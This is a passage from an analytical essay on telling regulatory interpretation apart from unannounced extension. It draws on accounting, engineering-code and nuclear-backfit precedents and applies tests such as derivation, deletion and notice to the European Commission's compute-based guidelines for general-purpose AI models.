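In 2018 the IASB had to decide what to do about cryptocurrencies, which its standards did not mention. IAS Plus' *Cryptocurrencies* lists three options set out by the IASB's staff. The IASB could write a new standard for investments, which might also cover gold or artwork held as a store of value. It could amend IAS 38, the standard on intangible assets, to exclude cryptocurrencies and bring them under another standard. Or it could leave the standards alone and ask the committee for an agenda decision. According to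 the same source, the IASB decided in November 2018 against a project of its own and asked the committee to consider an agenda decision.

The committee's answer, in the IFRS Foundation's *Holdings of Cryptocurrencies* (2019), covers only certain digital currencies. They must be recorded on a distributed ledger and secured by cryptography, have no government or other issuer, and give the holder no contract with anyone. The answer therefore does not cover a token that an issuer promises to redeem for dollars, because that promise gives the holder a contractual claim.

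IAS 38 defines an intangible asset as "an identifiable non-monetary asset without physical substance", and the committee considered each part of the definition separately. An asset is identifiable if the holder can separate it from the business and sell it, as holders of cryptocurrency can. It is non-monetary if it carries no right to a fixed or determinable number of units of currency, and cryptocurrency carries no such right. The committee gave no reasons for its conclusion on physical substance, which a digital currency plainly lacks.

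An asset that meets the definition can still fall outside IAS 38, which excludes financial assets and anything that another standard covers. A financial asset can be cash, a share in another company, one of several contractual rights, or a contract that the holder may settle in its own shares. The committee had already limited itself to assets without a contract, and a cryptocurrency is not a share in a company, so the only remaining possibility was cash.

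Under the guidance in another standard, IAS 32, currency is a financial asset because it is the medium of exchange and therefore the basis for measuring all transactions in accounts. The committee inferred that something counts as cash only if people pay and set prices with it widely enough for it to serve as that basis. Some cryptocurrencies could buy particular goods, but the committee knew of none that people used so widely. It concluded that cryptocurrencies did not "currently" have the characteristics of cash, which leaves room for a different answer if the way people use them changes.

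Finally, the committee checked whether cryptocurrency could count as inventory. The inventories standard covers intangible assets that a company holds for sale in the ordinary course of business, so it applies to a dealer's stock of cryptocurrency. Other holders apply IAS 38.

The inference about cash is the weakest step. The guidance explains why ordinary currency counts as a financial asset, but that reason is not necessarily a condition that everything else must meet. IAS Plus' *Holdings of cryptocurrencies* reports that comments on the draft decision were divided. Still, a somewhat looser test of cash would probably have given the same result in 2019, when few shops set their prices in bitcoin.

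IAS 38 may suit patents better than speculative investments, and investors may learn little from accounts that put the two together. That is a good argument for the new standard that the staff had proposed, but it would not have justified the committee in classifying bitcoin as cash to reach a more useful result.

### When an explanation changes what companies do

The accounting firm EY (2019) wrote that, after the decision, holders could no longer account for cryptocurrencies as financial instruments, or under the standard that companies use to devise a policy where no other standard applies. A 2021 agenda decision on cloud computing drew the complaint that the committee was in effect changing practice. The committee concluded that a company that pays to configure or customise a supplier's cloud software often has no intangible asset to record, because it does not control the software. Companies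 that had recorded such costs as assets had to reconsider that treatment.

The status of these decisions used to be unclear. BDO's *Recent agenda decisions* described them as not authoritative but "highly persuasive" in practice. After the Foundation revised its handbook in 2020, the financial reporting expert David Hardidge told INTHEBLACK, an Australian accountants' magazine, that companies should regard an agenda decision as a "mini-interpretation" that is mandatory by implication.

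In response to the complaint, the handbook states that an explanation's authority comes only from the standards, which companies already had to follow. An explanation may change how a company understands the standards, and the company may then have to change its accounts. If so, it should have enough time to, for example, gather new information or adapt its systems.

This is the argument that the rule always required the result. But if many competent accountants had read the text another way, that is some evidence that it did not settle the question. The committee's own criteria for changing a standard also include such disagreement. The disagreement is not conclusive, since companies can overlook a paragraph or copy each other's mistakes, but the committee then needs to show where the other reading fails, even if it gives companies extra time.

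### Three answers for a boiler maker

Committees at ASME, the American Society of Mechanical Engineers, can answer an engineer's question about its boiler code with an interpretation, an "intent interpretation" or a code case, depending on what the code already provides.

An ordinary interpretation clarifies what the code requires. ASME's *Codes and Standards Policies* (2012) prohibits using one to revise or create a requirement, or to approve a particular product. An interpretation needs at least two-thirds of the members who vote to raise no objection, and if a subcommittee makes the decision, no single interest group may hold a majority on it. A special committee of at least five can instead approve an interpretation unanimously.

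ASME's *Standards Inquiries, Interpretations and Cases* (2024), a training course for committee members, tells them to word each question so that they can answer yes or no. They may rewrite a question to make this possible. An engineer with a new valve therefore has to ask whether a named paragraph requires a particular test, rather than what the committee thinks of the valve. The committee may give only answers that the published text supports.

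The committee needs an intent interpretation when the text is wrong or contradicts itself. Its members cannot rely only on their memory of what they meant, because ASME issues an intent interpretation only if the committee also approves a revision that puts the intended meaning into the code. In 2012 the policy also allowed intent interpretations for ambiguous wording. According to the 2024 course, committees handle ambiguity through ordinary interpretations, which gives them more room to settle unclear wording without amending it.

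New materials and methods generally need a code case. ASME's *Boilers and Pressure Vessels Code Cases* (2023) explains that a case can permit a new material or process, offer an alternative to an existing requirement, or let engineers gain experience with a rule before the code includes it. The proposer must explain the need and the urgency. The case takes effect after public review and approval by a supervisory board. It does not automatically become part of the code's requirements, and engineers should check that the buyer and local authorities accept it.

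Code cases give the maker of a boiler in a new alloy a separate route to approval, so the committee can say that the code does not already allow the alloy. ASME intends to move the contents of cases into the code later, but this can take decades. The 2023 index still lists a case approved in May 1983, and another that ASME has revised 31 times. An AI standards body that adopts code cases should set a date for deciding whether to move each case into the main text.

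Code cases also mostly give manufacturers more options. An AI regulator without the power to make rules could not use code cases to put duties on a new class of models.

### Answering that the text is silent

The IEEE, an association of engineers that publishes standards for electronics and computing, went further in preparing its committees to admit a gap. Rules compiled by the IEEE Standards Association (2004) stated that an interpretation could not change what a standard meant, even to correct an error. The reason given was that a small group wrote each interpretation, and the responsible committee's vote on it was not the balanced ballot that the IEEE required to change a standard. The rules warned interpreters to separate what a standard said from what they thought, as experts, it should say, and from what they would like it to say.

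Committees also received template replies. If a standard was unclear or did not deal with the matter, the committee was to say so and add that "no distinction can be made between alternative implementations". It then referred the point to the group responsible for the next revision. Engineers who had built the product in different ways could therefore all claim to comply until somebody changed the text.

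Under a further guideline, interpreters were to resolve ambiguity in favour of the looser requirement. This protects manufacturers from unexpected requirements, but it suits a safety rule less well, because the people a dangerous product might harm bear the risk whenever the text is unclear. A committee would also take the guideline too far by applying it as soon as two people disagreed, before checking their readings against the rest of the text.

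### The same method for an AI model

Suppose a company in Europe sells a model that controls robots and asks a regulator whether it is a general-purpose AI model. If the regulator followed the accounting committee's approach, it would write down the Act's conditions and describe the product in neutral words before judging whether the Act covers it. It might describe the product as one neural network, trained on video and sensor recordings, that can steer warehouse arms, drones and delivery carts.

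The regulator would then check each condition separately to find which words cause the difficulty. The network is an AI model in any ordinary sense, and buyers can build it into a variety of systems. Tests can show how well it sorts parcels or avoids pedestrians. "Significant generality" is in doubt, as it was for the protein model, because everything the robot model does is a form of steering machines.

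The regulator should next look for an answer in the wording and context of the Act, and base its reasons on them. If they do not settle the question, it can say so and refer the gap to those who can amend the definition. Unlike an IEEE committee, the regulator must meanwhile decide whether to enforce the rule against this company.

Referral is easier in accounting because the IASB works alongside its committee and can cut the comment period on an amendment to 30 days when the issue is narrow and urgent. The Parliament and the Council would have to amend the AI Act's definition, and they act more slowly.

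Standards bodies do not always set up a committee for such questions, particularly in newer fields. The IFRS Foundation's sustainability board, the sister of the IASB, has no equivalent of the Interpretations Committee. The Foundation's *Finalising the amendments* notes that some commenters on the latest handbook wanted it to create one, or at least to consider the need.

The IEEE also writes AI standards, and its Standards Association's current *Standards Board Operations Manual* lets committees issue a "trial-use" standard when a technology is so new that the concepts for standardising it are still developing. The standard lapses after three years, and users can send comments until a published date at least twelve months before then. To turn it into a full standard, the committee must open a revision project and hold a new ballot, in which at least 75% of those voting for or against must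 approve the text.

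## Tests for detecting an unannounced extension

When a regulator announces that an old rule covers a new kind of model, outsiders can usually compare the announcement only with the rule and the regulator's earlier statements. Seven questions can help them tell an interpretation from an extension. The questions about derivation, deletion, new duties, notice and consistency come from law, although courts use them for different purposes. The coverage count and the symmetry question combine ideas from the cases and are not established legal tests. Most of the seven can also be asked in reverse to detect whether a rule has been narrowed without announcement. For example, outsiders can ask whether someone who was in breach yesterday complies today without having changed anything.

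### Derivation

One test, from *Hoctor*, the case of the eight-foot fence, is whether the result follows from the text or the official had to make a choice that the text leaves open. It detects requirements that an official has simply picked. Suppose an official issued a guideline that a model performs a "wide range" of tasks if it performs at least twelve. A reader can reason from "wide range" to "more than two or three", but not to twelve rather than ten or fifteen.

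Nearly every decision about a borderline case would fail this test if it were applied strictly, since all of them involve some choice. A skilled lawyer can also make a choice look like a deduction. One precaution is to give the text to people who have not seen the regulator's answer and see whether they reach the same one.

### Deletion

Courts generally presume that each condition in a rule has some effect. The International Court of Justice relied on this presumption when it rejected Costa Rica's widest reading of "commerce". A reader can apply it by crossing out one condition and listing what the rule would then cover. If the official reading covers exactly the same things, the condition no longer excludes anything under that reading.

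A law might require extra safeguards for models that give "substantial" help to someone making a biological weapon. If the regulator counts any accurate answer about biology as substantial help, the law covers every competent chatbot, and deleting the word "substantial" would not change which models it covers.

The test can raise a false alarm when a word never had any effect, since drafters sometimes repeat themselves. A condition can also lose its effect because the world has changed. If every new model on sale exceeds a compute threshold, the threshold excludes none of them, even though everybody still counts operations the same way. The test also misses a reading that weakens a condition without removing it. If "substantial" still excluded one very poor chatbot, the regulator's reading would pass.

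### New duty

The next test is whether someone who fully complied yesterday is in breach today despite doing nothing differently. EU judges asked a similar question about the European Commission's code of conduct, as did American judges in *American Mining Congress*. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) has a written procedure for this problem.

Because American reactors run for decades, the NRC's staff may come to read a safety regulation differently from the colleagues who licensed a plant. The owner might then have to replace equipment that the agency once approved. Section 50.109 of the NRC's regulations (eCFR, *Backfitting*, as of July 2026) defines a "backfit" as a change to a plant's equipment, design, procedures or organisation that results from a new or amended regulation, or from a staff interpretation that is new or differs from an earlier one. For a plant with an operating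 licence, the comparison with earlier rules and interpretations generally starts from the date of that licence.

The NRC therefore has to treat a reinterpretation much like an amendment, even if the new reading is better. Before imposing a backfit, it must show in a documented analysis that the change would substantially increase public safety or national security, and that this increase justifies the cost. The analysis can cover the risk of a radioactive release, workers' exposure to radiation and the cost of shutting the plant during the work.

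The NRC can skip this analysis in three situations:

1. The plant needs the change to comply with its licence, existing rules or its owner's written commitments.
2. The public needs the change for adequate protection.
3. The NRC is defining or redefining how much protection is adequate.

Staff must still document their reasons, but they may act first when the matter is urgent. In May 1986, two days after an unplanned reactor shutdown at the Palisades plant in Michigan, the NRC told the owner to keep the plant shut until it had understood and corrected the equipment failures. Less than four weeks later, Keppler (1986) forwarded an analysis of the instruction in *Plant Specific Backfit Regulatory Analysis*. He classified the instruction as a backfit because it was a new staff position that no regulation, licence or commitment had imposed.

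The exceptions for adequate protection matter because the NRC may not consider cost when it sets or enforces that level of protection. The D.C. Circuit held this in 1987, two years after the NRC added its cost-benefit test, as the court recounted in *Union of Concerned Scientists v. U.S. Nuclear Regulatory Com'n* (1989). The NRC then clarified the rule, and the court upheld it, according to ELR's case summary, *Union of Concerned Scientists v. NRC* (1989).

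### Old mistakes and new readings

The compliance exception could make the backfit rule useless. If the staff adopt a stricter reading, every plant built to the old reading appears to be out of compliance, and the staff could order changes without the full analysis. To prevent this, the NRC in 1985 limited the exception to owners who had failed to meet "known and established standards" because of an omission or a mistake of fact, and stated that new or modified interpretations did not qualify.

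That limit decided a dispute over the Byron and Braidwood plants in Illinois. In October 2015 the NRC used the compliance exception against their owner, Exelon, over safety valves that Exelon had not shown to work when water passed through them. According to Exelon's second appeal, the staff reasoned that the known standard banned letting one category of fault develop into a more serious one, and that earlier staff had made a mistake of fact by not requiring proof that the valves could handle water. But the claim that earlier staff should have required more proof is a judgement about the standard, not a mistake of fact.

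Exelon lost its first appeal and won the second in September 2016. According to the law firm Morgan Lewis (2016), the NRC official who decided the second appeal repeatedly acknowledged the technical issues but found neither an omission nor a mistake of fact. So the staff could have been right about the valves and still have needed a full analysis.

In *Summary of COMSECY-16-0020 Recommendation on Revision of Guidance Concerning Consideration of Cost*, NRC lawyer Averbach (2016) later explained how to separate a mistake from a new reading. The staff must judge the earlier decision by the methods experts used at the time. A calculation error counts as a mistake if those methods would have exposed it, but a flaw that only later science revealed does not, and neither does a new view of facts already understood. Averbach also tells staff to consider first whether the public needs the change for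 adequate protection, because if it does, they need no argument about compliance. Even under the compliance exception, they should give cost some consideration, particularly if many years have passed since the approval.

An AI regulator could use the same distinction. If a developer accidentally reported only half of a model's training operations, a regulator that corrects the total is still enforcing the old rule. But if the regulator already knew the full training history and starts counting a kind of operation it previously left out, it has changed its interpretation of the rule.

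### Criticism of the backfit rule

The Union of Concerned Scientists, the advocacy group that challenged the rule in court, thinks the rule blocks safety improvements. Lyman (2020), in *UCS views on backfitting and forward-fitting policy*, points to proposals the NRC rejected after the Fukushima accident, including filtered vents and faster transfer of spent fuel to dry casks. He objects to the decision in Exelon's favour. He says the NRC's cost-benefit calculations count radiological harm only within 50 miles and assume decontamination takes less than a year, and that its guidelines ignore terrorist attacks. He also questions whether requiring a plant to take account of better information about external hazards is a backfit.

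The public submission *NUREG-1409 Comments* (2020) adds that operators had already met the relevant requirements at five other reactors by upgrading a different set of valves. It claims that these upgrades were faster and cheaper than Exelon's appeals. The NRC may nevertheless make such changes harder to impose. Nuclear News' *A closer look at the NRC’s reactor licensing revamp* (2026) describes a July 2026 proposal to set thresholds for design changes that the agency initiates under two other parts of its regulations.

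Most of these criticisms concern what the NRC must prove after it identifies a backfit. A regulator could require its staff to declare every new interpretation without requiring a cost-benefit analysis. Lyman's question about hazards is harder to answer, because a duty to protect a plant against floods may always have included floods larger than the original engineers expected.

The new-duty test is also unreliable when people disagree about the earlier position. GAO, which audits federal agencies for Congress, found that NRC had not put some backfits through its review process because managers and technical staff disagreed about what counted as a backfit. A company may also wrongly believe that it was already complying because it misread a clear rule, and a regulator that corrects the misreading has not created a new duty.

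The test does not detect some new interpretations. In what the NRC calls "forward fitting", the agency approves a plant owner's request only if the owner also accepts a new interpretation. An owner that requests nothing keeps its old duties, so the new interpretation puts no owner in breach for carrying on as before.

### Notice

One test is whether a careful reader could have foreseen the result. American courts apply this test under the fair notice doctrine, which stops an agency from punishing people for breaking a requirement they had no reasonable way to identify.

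The leading case is *General Electric v. EPA* (1995). At a shop in Georgia, General Electric dismantled old electrical transformers containing PCBs, a group of toxic chemicals. The EPA's regulations let companies drain a transformer, rinse it with solvent and burn the contaminated liquids. General Electric added a step. It distilled the used solvent by boiling it and collecting the vapour, reused the clean part and burned the rest. The agency decided that the regulations prohibited this and fined the company $25,000.

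The D.C. Circuit accepted the agency's reading as permissible but cancelled the fine. It held that a company acting in good faith must be able to tell with "ascertainable certainty" what the agency expects by reading the regulations and the agency's other public statements. The regulations were unclear about the extra step, and officials in different parts of the agency had interpreted them differently.

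A lack of notice also harms the regulator. Mintz (2016) argues that courts have rejected too many new EPA regulations for lack of notice, and that unclear rules weaken the agency's staff in settlement negotiations.

The case also shows how the test can mislead, because the court upheld the agency's reading even though the company had no fair warning of it. Under *Kisor*, a court would no longer defer to a reading that surprises people, but such a reading can still be correct. Ample warning also does not give a regulator a power it lacks. Developers have a motive to claim surprise, so what independent lawyers wrote about the rule before the announcement is better evidence.

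### Coverage count

An outsider can also list the models that a rule covers before and after an interpretation. Comparing the lists shows how much the interpretation matters in practice, which is especially useful when the regulator calls it a minor clarification.

The comparison should apply both readings to the same list of models on the same day. Suppose a regulator's register grows from ten models to sixteen in a year. If five of the new entries are new releases that clearly meet every condition, the regulator's interpretation can account for only one of the six additions.

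The number of models a reading adds does not show whether the reading is right. A rule can properly cover many new things, as in *Massachusetts v. EPA*, while a regulator may be extending a rule by adding even one model if that model clearly fails a condition. Outsiders may also have to estimate the number, since developers do not always publish how much compute they used.

### Consistency

A regulator's claim that a rule always covered something is less credible if the regulator or the legislature earlier said or assumed the opposite. In the tobacco case, *Brown & Williamson*, both the agency and Congress had done so.

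But the earlier statement may have been the mistake, as it was when the EPA denied that it could regulate greenhouse gases. If every past denial were decisive, an agency could permanently narrow a law by misreading it once.

### Symmetry

The last question, also part of the synthesis, is whether the regulator would accept the same method if that method narrowed the rule. This question detects methods that officials use only when they like the result.

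Suppose a regulator applies a law to a model that fails one of the law's conditions, arguing that the law's purpose is to prevent harm. A developer whose model meets every condition could then argue that it should be exempt because it is harmless. If the regulator replies that only the text matters, it cannot rely on purpose alone to cover the first model.

Legal systems sometimes deliberately favour one direction. Courts often resolve doubts about criminal statutes in favour of the accused, and EU courts usually read exceptions strictly. An official can also pass this test by ignoring the text in both directions.

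### A distilled model

In this invented example, a law applies to any model whose training took more than 10^26 operations. A developer used 2 × 10^26 operations to train a large parent model. It then distilled the parent into a smaller student model, using 3 × 10^24 operations to train the student on the parent's answers.

If only the student's own training counts, its total is 3% of the threshold and the law does not apply. If the parent's operations count as well, the total is 2.03 × 10^26, about twice the threshold, and the law applies.

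Fifty models are on the market. Six exceed the threshold through their own training, 20 are students of those six, and the other 24 fall below it on either reading. After saying nothing about students for a year, the regulator announces that the law has always required developers to add the parent's operations to the student's.

**Derivation.** The regulator must assume that the parent model's training is part of the student's, which the law does not state. It can argue that the student learned from answers the parent could give only because the parent had been trained. But a pupil taught for a year by someone who studied for twenty years has still studied for only one year. The assumption also has no obvious limit, because the parent may have learned from text written by an earlier model, whose training would then count too.

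The narrower reading also requires deciding whether to count the operations the parent used to produce the answers as part of the student's training. If they came to 10^24, counting them would raise the student's total to 4 × 10^24, which is 4% of the threshold, so the result would not change.

**Deletion.** The threshold still excludes 24 models, so it has some effect. But under the wider reading, the law would cover any student whose parent exceeds the threshold, even if the student's own training took a single operation. If the parent had instead used 9.8 × 10^25 operations, just below the threshold, the combined total would be 1.01 × 10^26, and the law would oddly cover the small student but not its more powerful parent.

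**New duty.** A company that was selling a student model yesterday without any of the safeguards the law requires is in breach today. The regulator can reply that its year of silence was not approval. The company would have a much stronger case if the regulator had told it in writing that the law did not apply.

Under the notice test, the word "training" gives little warning that another model's operations count. Distillation was already common when the legislature passed the law, so a cautious lawyer might have raised the question but could not have answered it with any certainty.

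The coverage count rises from 6 models to 26 under the new reading. Both figures come from the same list on the same day, so the change in reading accounts for the whole increase.

**Consistency.** Suppose the legislature's official cost estimate named the models the law was expected to cover and left out student models already on sale. That omission would be better evidence against the wider reading than the regulator's silence, although the people who prepared the estimate may have overlooked small models.

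**Symmetry.** The regulator adds the parent model's operations to a model's total because they contributed to its abilities. Another developer used 1.5 × 10^26 operations, half of them on failed training that it discarded. By the regulator's reasoning, only 7.5 × 10^25 would count, and the law would not apply. If the regulator objects that the law counts operations whether or not they were useful, it undermines its reason for adding the parent model's operations.

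The word "training" may give some support to the wider reading, but on these facts the regulator is probably extending the law. It may have a good reason, since a student model can acquire much of its parent's ability, but that is an argument for amending the law.

Different facts could reverse this conclusion. If the cost estimate had included the students, the wider reading would be much stronger. Some developers also make a smaller model by cutting parts out of a large network and training what remains. Such a model keeps parameters from the original training, so leaving out the operations used in that training would probably narrow the law.

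### Why no test is enough by itself

Suppose a fifty-first model goes on sale in the same invented market. It has an architecture that nobody had tried when the legislature passed the law, and its training took 1.2 × 10^26 operations. The law sets no condition on architecture, so it clearly covers the model. But the developer had assumed the law covered only familiar designs and had prepared none of the safeguards.

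| Test | Basis | Adding the parent's operations | Covering the new architecture |
|---|---|---|---|
| Derivation | Law | Needs an unstated premise | Follows from the total |
| Deletion | Law | Student's own total stops mattering | Threshold works as before |
| New duty | Law | Likely | Appears so to the developer |
| Notice | Law | Weak | Clear text, but a surprised developer |
| Coverage count | Synthesis | 6 to 26 | 6 to 7 |
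| Consistency | Law | Conflicts with the cost estimate | No earlier statement |
| Symmetry | Synthesis | Fails if the regulator counts failed training | Passes |

A critic who looked only at the number of models added and the developer's surprise would object to both decisions. The derivation and deletion tests distinguish the decisions better, but they depend on judgements about meaning, and officials who want to extend a rule may persuade themselves that the text requires it. The number of models added is harder to dispute. If a supposed clarification adds 20 models that were already on sale, the regulator should have to identify the words that covered them all along.

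## The European Commission's guidelines on AI models and agents

EU rules on general-purpose AI models became enforceable on 2 August 2026, as Euronews reported in *EU rules on AI models become enforceable. What's going to change?* (2026), and the European Commission can now fine providers of these models. The Commission had explained how it interprets the rules' main terms a year earlier in *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025). The guidelines cover which models are general-purpose, which operations count as training, and when a company that alters someone else's model takes on a provider's duties.

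The text of July 2025 was formally a draft. According to the *Overview of Guidelines for GPAI Models* (2025) on artificialintelligenceact.eu, the Commission planned to adopt it once translators had finished. The text is now available in all 24 official languages on the European Commission's web page *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 96 of the AI Act requires the Commission to write guidelines on putting the law into practice, but does not give it the power to amend the Act.

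### How EU lawyers read a law

Under the Court of Justice's usual formula, from *Merck* (1983), a judge must consider a provision's wording, its context and the aims of the rules it belongs to. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026), a report on how AI companies should assign responsibility for risk, uses the common names for these steps. Literal interpretation concerns the ordinary meaning of the text, systematic interpretation the surrounding text and related law, and teleological (or purposive) interpretation the purpose of a term or a law.

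The literal step takes more work in the EU than in most countries because every language version of a law has equal authority. The Court held in *CILFIT* that interpreters must compare the versions. Recitals belong to the systematic step. They can explain an article, but under *Nilsson* (1998) they have no binding force and cannot justify a reading that clearly contradicts the article's wording.

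The report on risk also considers two general principles. *Effet utile* favours the reading that lets a provision work in practice, and proportionality requires that a burden go no further than necessary to achieve its aim. These principles often conflict. *Effet utile* favours covering a company that has split a product into pieces to avoid a duty, while proportionality favours sparing a small firm that has barely changed a model. The Commission has used both kinds of argument about AI, so an outsider should first check whether the provision's wording allows the result.

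### The 10^23 criterion

The Commission thought it impossible to list the tasks that make a model general-purpose under Article 3(63), and it wanted a test that small companies could easily apply to themselves. Its indicative criterion is that the model's training took more than 10^23 operations and that the model can generate language (as text or speech), images from text, or video from text.

The figure of 10^23 operations comes indirectly from Recital 98, which states that models with at least a billion parameters, trained with "a large amount of data" by self-supervision at scale, should count as general and competent at many tasks. The recital does not say how much data is large. The Commission combined size and data into one measure, training compute, which for many language models is roughly six times the number of parameters multiplied by the number of tokens (words or pieces of words)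 in the training data. A model with a billion parameters therefore reaches 10^23 operations after about 17 trillion tokens.

To justify the figure, the Commission estimated the training compute of eight widely used models, which it did not name. The estimates ranged from 7.5 × 10^22 to 6.5 × 10^23. The largest model has 3.8 billion parameters but falls below the threshold because its developer used only 3.3 trillion tokens. Recital 98 seems to include this model, since few people would call 3.3 trillion tokens a small amount of data. The smallest model has 600 million parameters, fewer than the recital mentions, but exceeds the threshold because its developer used 36 trillion tokens. The criterion therefore only approximates the recital, which is itself only a guide to the article.

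The requirement about language and images draws on Recital 99, which calls large generative models "a typical example" of general-purpose AI. The Commission adds that language lets a model communicate, store knowledge and reason, and that no other kind of output brings such a wide range of abilities. That makes language a good sign of generality, but Article 3(63) does not require language.

On a systematic reading, the number cannot be a condition either. The legislature set a figure for systemic risk in Article 51 but put none in Article 3(63), and it gave the Commission no power to add one. A fixed threshold of 10^23 would be a free choice, like the eight-foot fence.

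Paragraph 20 of the guidelines avoids this problem. A model that meets the criterion but, "exceptionally", lacks the generality or the range of tasks is not a general-purpose model, and a model that misses the criterion but has both is one. The European Commission's *General FAQ* likewise calls the criterion "not an absolute rule". The worked examples show how this operates for models trained with 10^24 operations, ten times the threshold:

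| What the model does | Does it meet the criterion? | The Commission's answer |
|---|---|---|
| Generates text after training on a broad range of writing | Yes | Probably general-purpose |
| Transcribes speech | Yes, since it generates text | Not general-purpose if that is all it does well |
| Makes songs from written prompts | Yes, since it generates sung words | Not general-purpose if that is all it does well |
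| Plays chess or video games | No | Not general-purpose if that is all it does well |
| Models the weather | No | Not general-purpose if that is all it does well |

In every row, the answer depends on what the model can do, so the statutory conditions still have an effect. Without paragraph 20, the company behind a transcription model would have a provider's duties simply because the model took a lot of compute to train. The criterion also passes the symmetry test, because the same kind of evidence can exclude a model or include one.

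In one careless example, the Commission writes that a model for sharpening images meets the criterion because it can generate images. But the criterion mentions only images made from text, which such a model does not produce. The mistake does not affect the result, because the Commission then excludes the model as too narrow.

The word "exceptionally" could cause more trouble. It is harmless while nearly all broadly capable models generate language. If models for robots or proteins became much more general, they would still not meet the criterion, and their developers might stop reading there. An enforcer that relied only on the criterion would narrow the Act, regardless of what paragraph 20 permits.

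### What changed after consultation

The Commission consulted the public on its threshold from 22 April to 22 May 2025, then raised it tenfold. Its *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope* (2025) had proposed 10^22 operations. By the same arithmetic, a model with a billion parameters reaches that level after training on about 1.7 trillion tokens.

The reason, given in a footnote to the final text, is that universities and non-profit research groups had trained several of the models behind the first figure only for research, and the Commission decided that these did not represent the models the Act should cover. The Act gives this some support, since placing a model on the market means supplying it in the course of a commercial activity. But Recital 98 describes models by size and data, and being trained by a university does not make a model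 less general.

Suppose a company sells a model trained with 3 × 10^22 operations. In April 2025 the draft would have presumed that the Act covered the model. Three months later the criterion indicated the opposite, though nobody had amended the Act. The Commission could raise the threshold tenfold because the Act's text does not determine where it should be. The company's legal position did not change, because its duties depend on whether its model meets the definition. The threshold only helps the company decide how closely to check that.

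The Commission also softened the language. In the draft, the threshold created a "rebuttable presumption", which suggests that a company must prove that it is not covered. In the final text, the threshold is an indicative criterion, although a later paragraph still refers to 10^23 as the level at which a model is "presumed" to be general-purpose.

The consultation draft listed a model trained only on code as out of scope, because it could do only a narrow set of tasks. The final guidelines omit this example and state in a footnote that "text" includes code. A large coding model therefore meets the criterion, and its developer must now decide for itself whether building a website, finding a security flaw and translating a program into another language are distinct tasks or one. The draft expressly left the final decision open, so the consistency test counts only slightly against the change,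 though a sentence explaining it would have helped.

### Which operations count

The guidelines use "training compute" in two senses. A provider counts only the operations that directly update a model's parameters when deciding whether the model is general-purpose. The provider uses a cumulative count when deciding whether the model poses systemic risk, because Article 51 refers to the "cumulative" amount. Recital 111 explains that this includes activities meant to improve the model before deployment, "such as pre-training, synthetic data generation and fine-tuning".

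The Commission therefore adopts a general rule that providers should count all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. If a developer generates 100 samples of private training data and keeps the best ten, it must count the operations used to generate all 100. If it builds a model by merging the parameters of older ones, it must also count the compute used to train those. It may leave out compute used for safety testing, for failed experiments that taught its staff something, and for generating synthetic data that anyone can download.

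The developer may also leave out the operations that trained a parent model used in distillation. The Commission thus chose the narrower reading on the question raised by the invented example of the student and its parent. With that example's figures, the student would stay below 10^25 operations even if the parent's answers were private and the developer had to count the operations used to generate them.

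The recital offers some support for this, since it mentions generating synthetic data but not training the model that generates it. But the exception fits badly with the Commission's general rule, since the parent's training surely contributed to what the student can do, and the guidelines give no reason for leaving that training out. The case for the exception is weakest when a developer trains a parent only to teach a student.

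The exception affects only a presumption, so a distilled model's abilities can still bring it under Article 51 at any level of compute. If the Commission used the exception to ignore such a model's known abilities, it would be narrowing the Act.

Providers may use any method of counting that they judge accurate to within 30%. One of the eight reference models, an image generator, comes to about 1.08 × 10^23 operations, so an honest developer could have placed it above or below the threshold. The Commission also wants all operations counted equally, whatever their floating-point precision. This rule settles doubts about low-precision arithmetic but does not mention integers.

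### The one-third rule

Recital 97 states that companies may modify or fine-tune general-purpose models "into new models". The Act does not specify how much a company must change a model to become the provider of a new one. According to the Commission, the modification must significantly change the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative criterion is whether the modification used more than a third of the compute that trained the original.

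For a model trained with 10^25 operations, the one-third threshold is about 3.3 × 10^24. A company that fine-tunes such a model with 10^23 operations, enough to train a small general-purpose model from scratch, has used only 1% of the original compute and is far below the threshold. When a company further trains all of a model's parameters, compute grows in proportion to the data, so reaching the threshold takes roughly a third as much data as the original training. If the original developer used 15 trillion tokens, the company would need about five trillion. The Commission accepts that few modifications reach this level today.

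Sometimes the modifier cannot know or estimate the original figure. The guidelines then substitute a third of 10^25 if the original model has systemic risk, and a third of 10^23 if it does not. The difference can be large:

| Original model | Threshold if the modifier knows the original compute | Threshold if it cannot know or estimate it |
|---|---|---|
| 5 × 10^25 operations, systemic risk | 1.7 × 10^25 | 3.3 × 10^24 |
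| 9 × 10^24 operations, no systemic risk | 3 × 10^24 | 3.3 × 10^22 |

In the second row, the threshold is 90 times lower for a modifier that lacks the information. Two companies could make the same change to the same model, and only the worse-informed one would count as a provider. A fallback has to use some number, but the different outcomes don't depend on whether the change was significant.

The one-third threshold cannot be derived from the Act. The Commission cites its general guide to EU product rules, the Blue Guide, under which a product may count as new after important changes to its performance, purpose or type. This supports testing whether a change is significant, but it would support a threshold of a quarter or a half equally well. The guidelines explain that the threshold is relative because training a large model on the same new data takes more compute than training a small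 one, so a fixed number would treat modifiers unequally. The only reason they give for choosing one third is that a model modified this heavily is expected to have changed significantly.

A Commission spokesperson said that many European businesses modify existing models, and that a company making a small modification should not bear all the Act's obligations (The Stack, *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*). Proportionality is a good practical reason to have some threshold, but, like the Blue Guide, it does not determine what the fraction should be.

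The one-third rule remains an interpretation only if it is treated as a sign of significant change. The guidelines call it indicative, but they have no counterpart to paragraph 20 explaining what happens when the sign is wrong. The FAQ is firmer. It says that companies become providers "specifically when" they use more than a third of the original compute, so someone who read only the FAQ would mistake the fraction for the legal test.

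The April draft used fixed thresholds for modifiers, about 3 × 10^21 operations for the ordinary duties and 3 × 10^24 for the heavier ones. It also had a rule, absent from the final version, for modifications that bring a model's total compute over the systemic-risk threshold. Suppose a developer trains a model with 8 × 10^24 operations, below that threshold, and another company adds 2.5 × 10^24. The total of 1.05 × 10^25 is over the threshold, although the second company used only 31% as much compute as the first. Under the draft, the second company would have been presumed to be the provider of a model with systemic risk if it could reasonably be expected to know the original figure. The AI Office reasoned that nobody else would have assessed the risks.

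Under the final criterion alone, neither company owes the heavier duties, even though Article 51 presumes that a model above 10^25 has high-impact capabilities. The Commission seems to have narrowed the scope of these duties without saying so, unless it treats crossing that threshold as a significant change in systemic risk, which its stated principle would allow.

### Small changes with large effects

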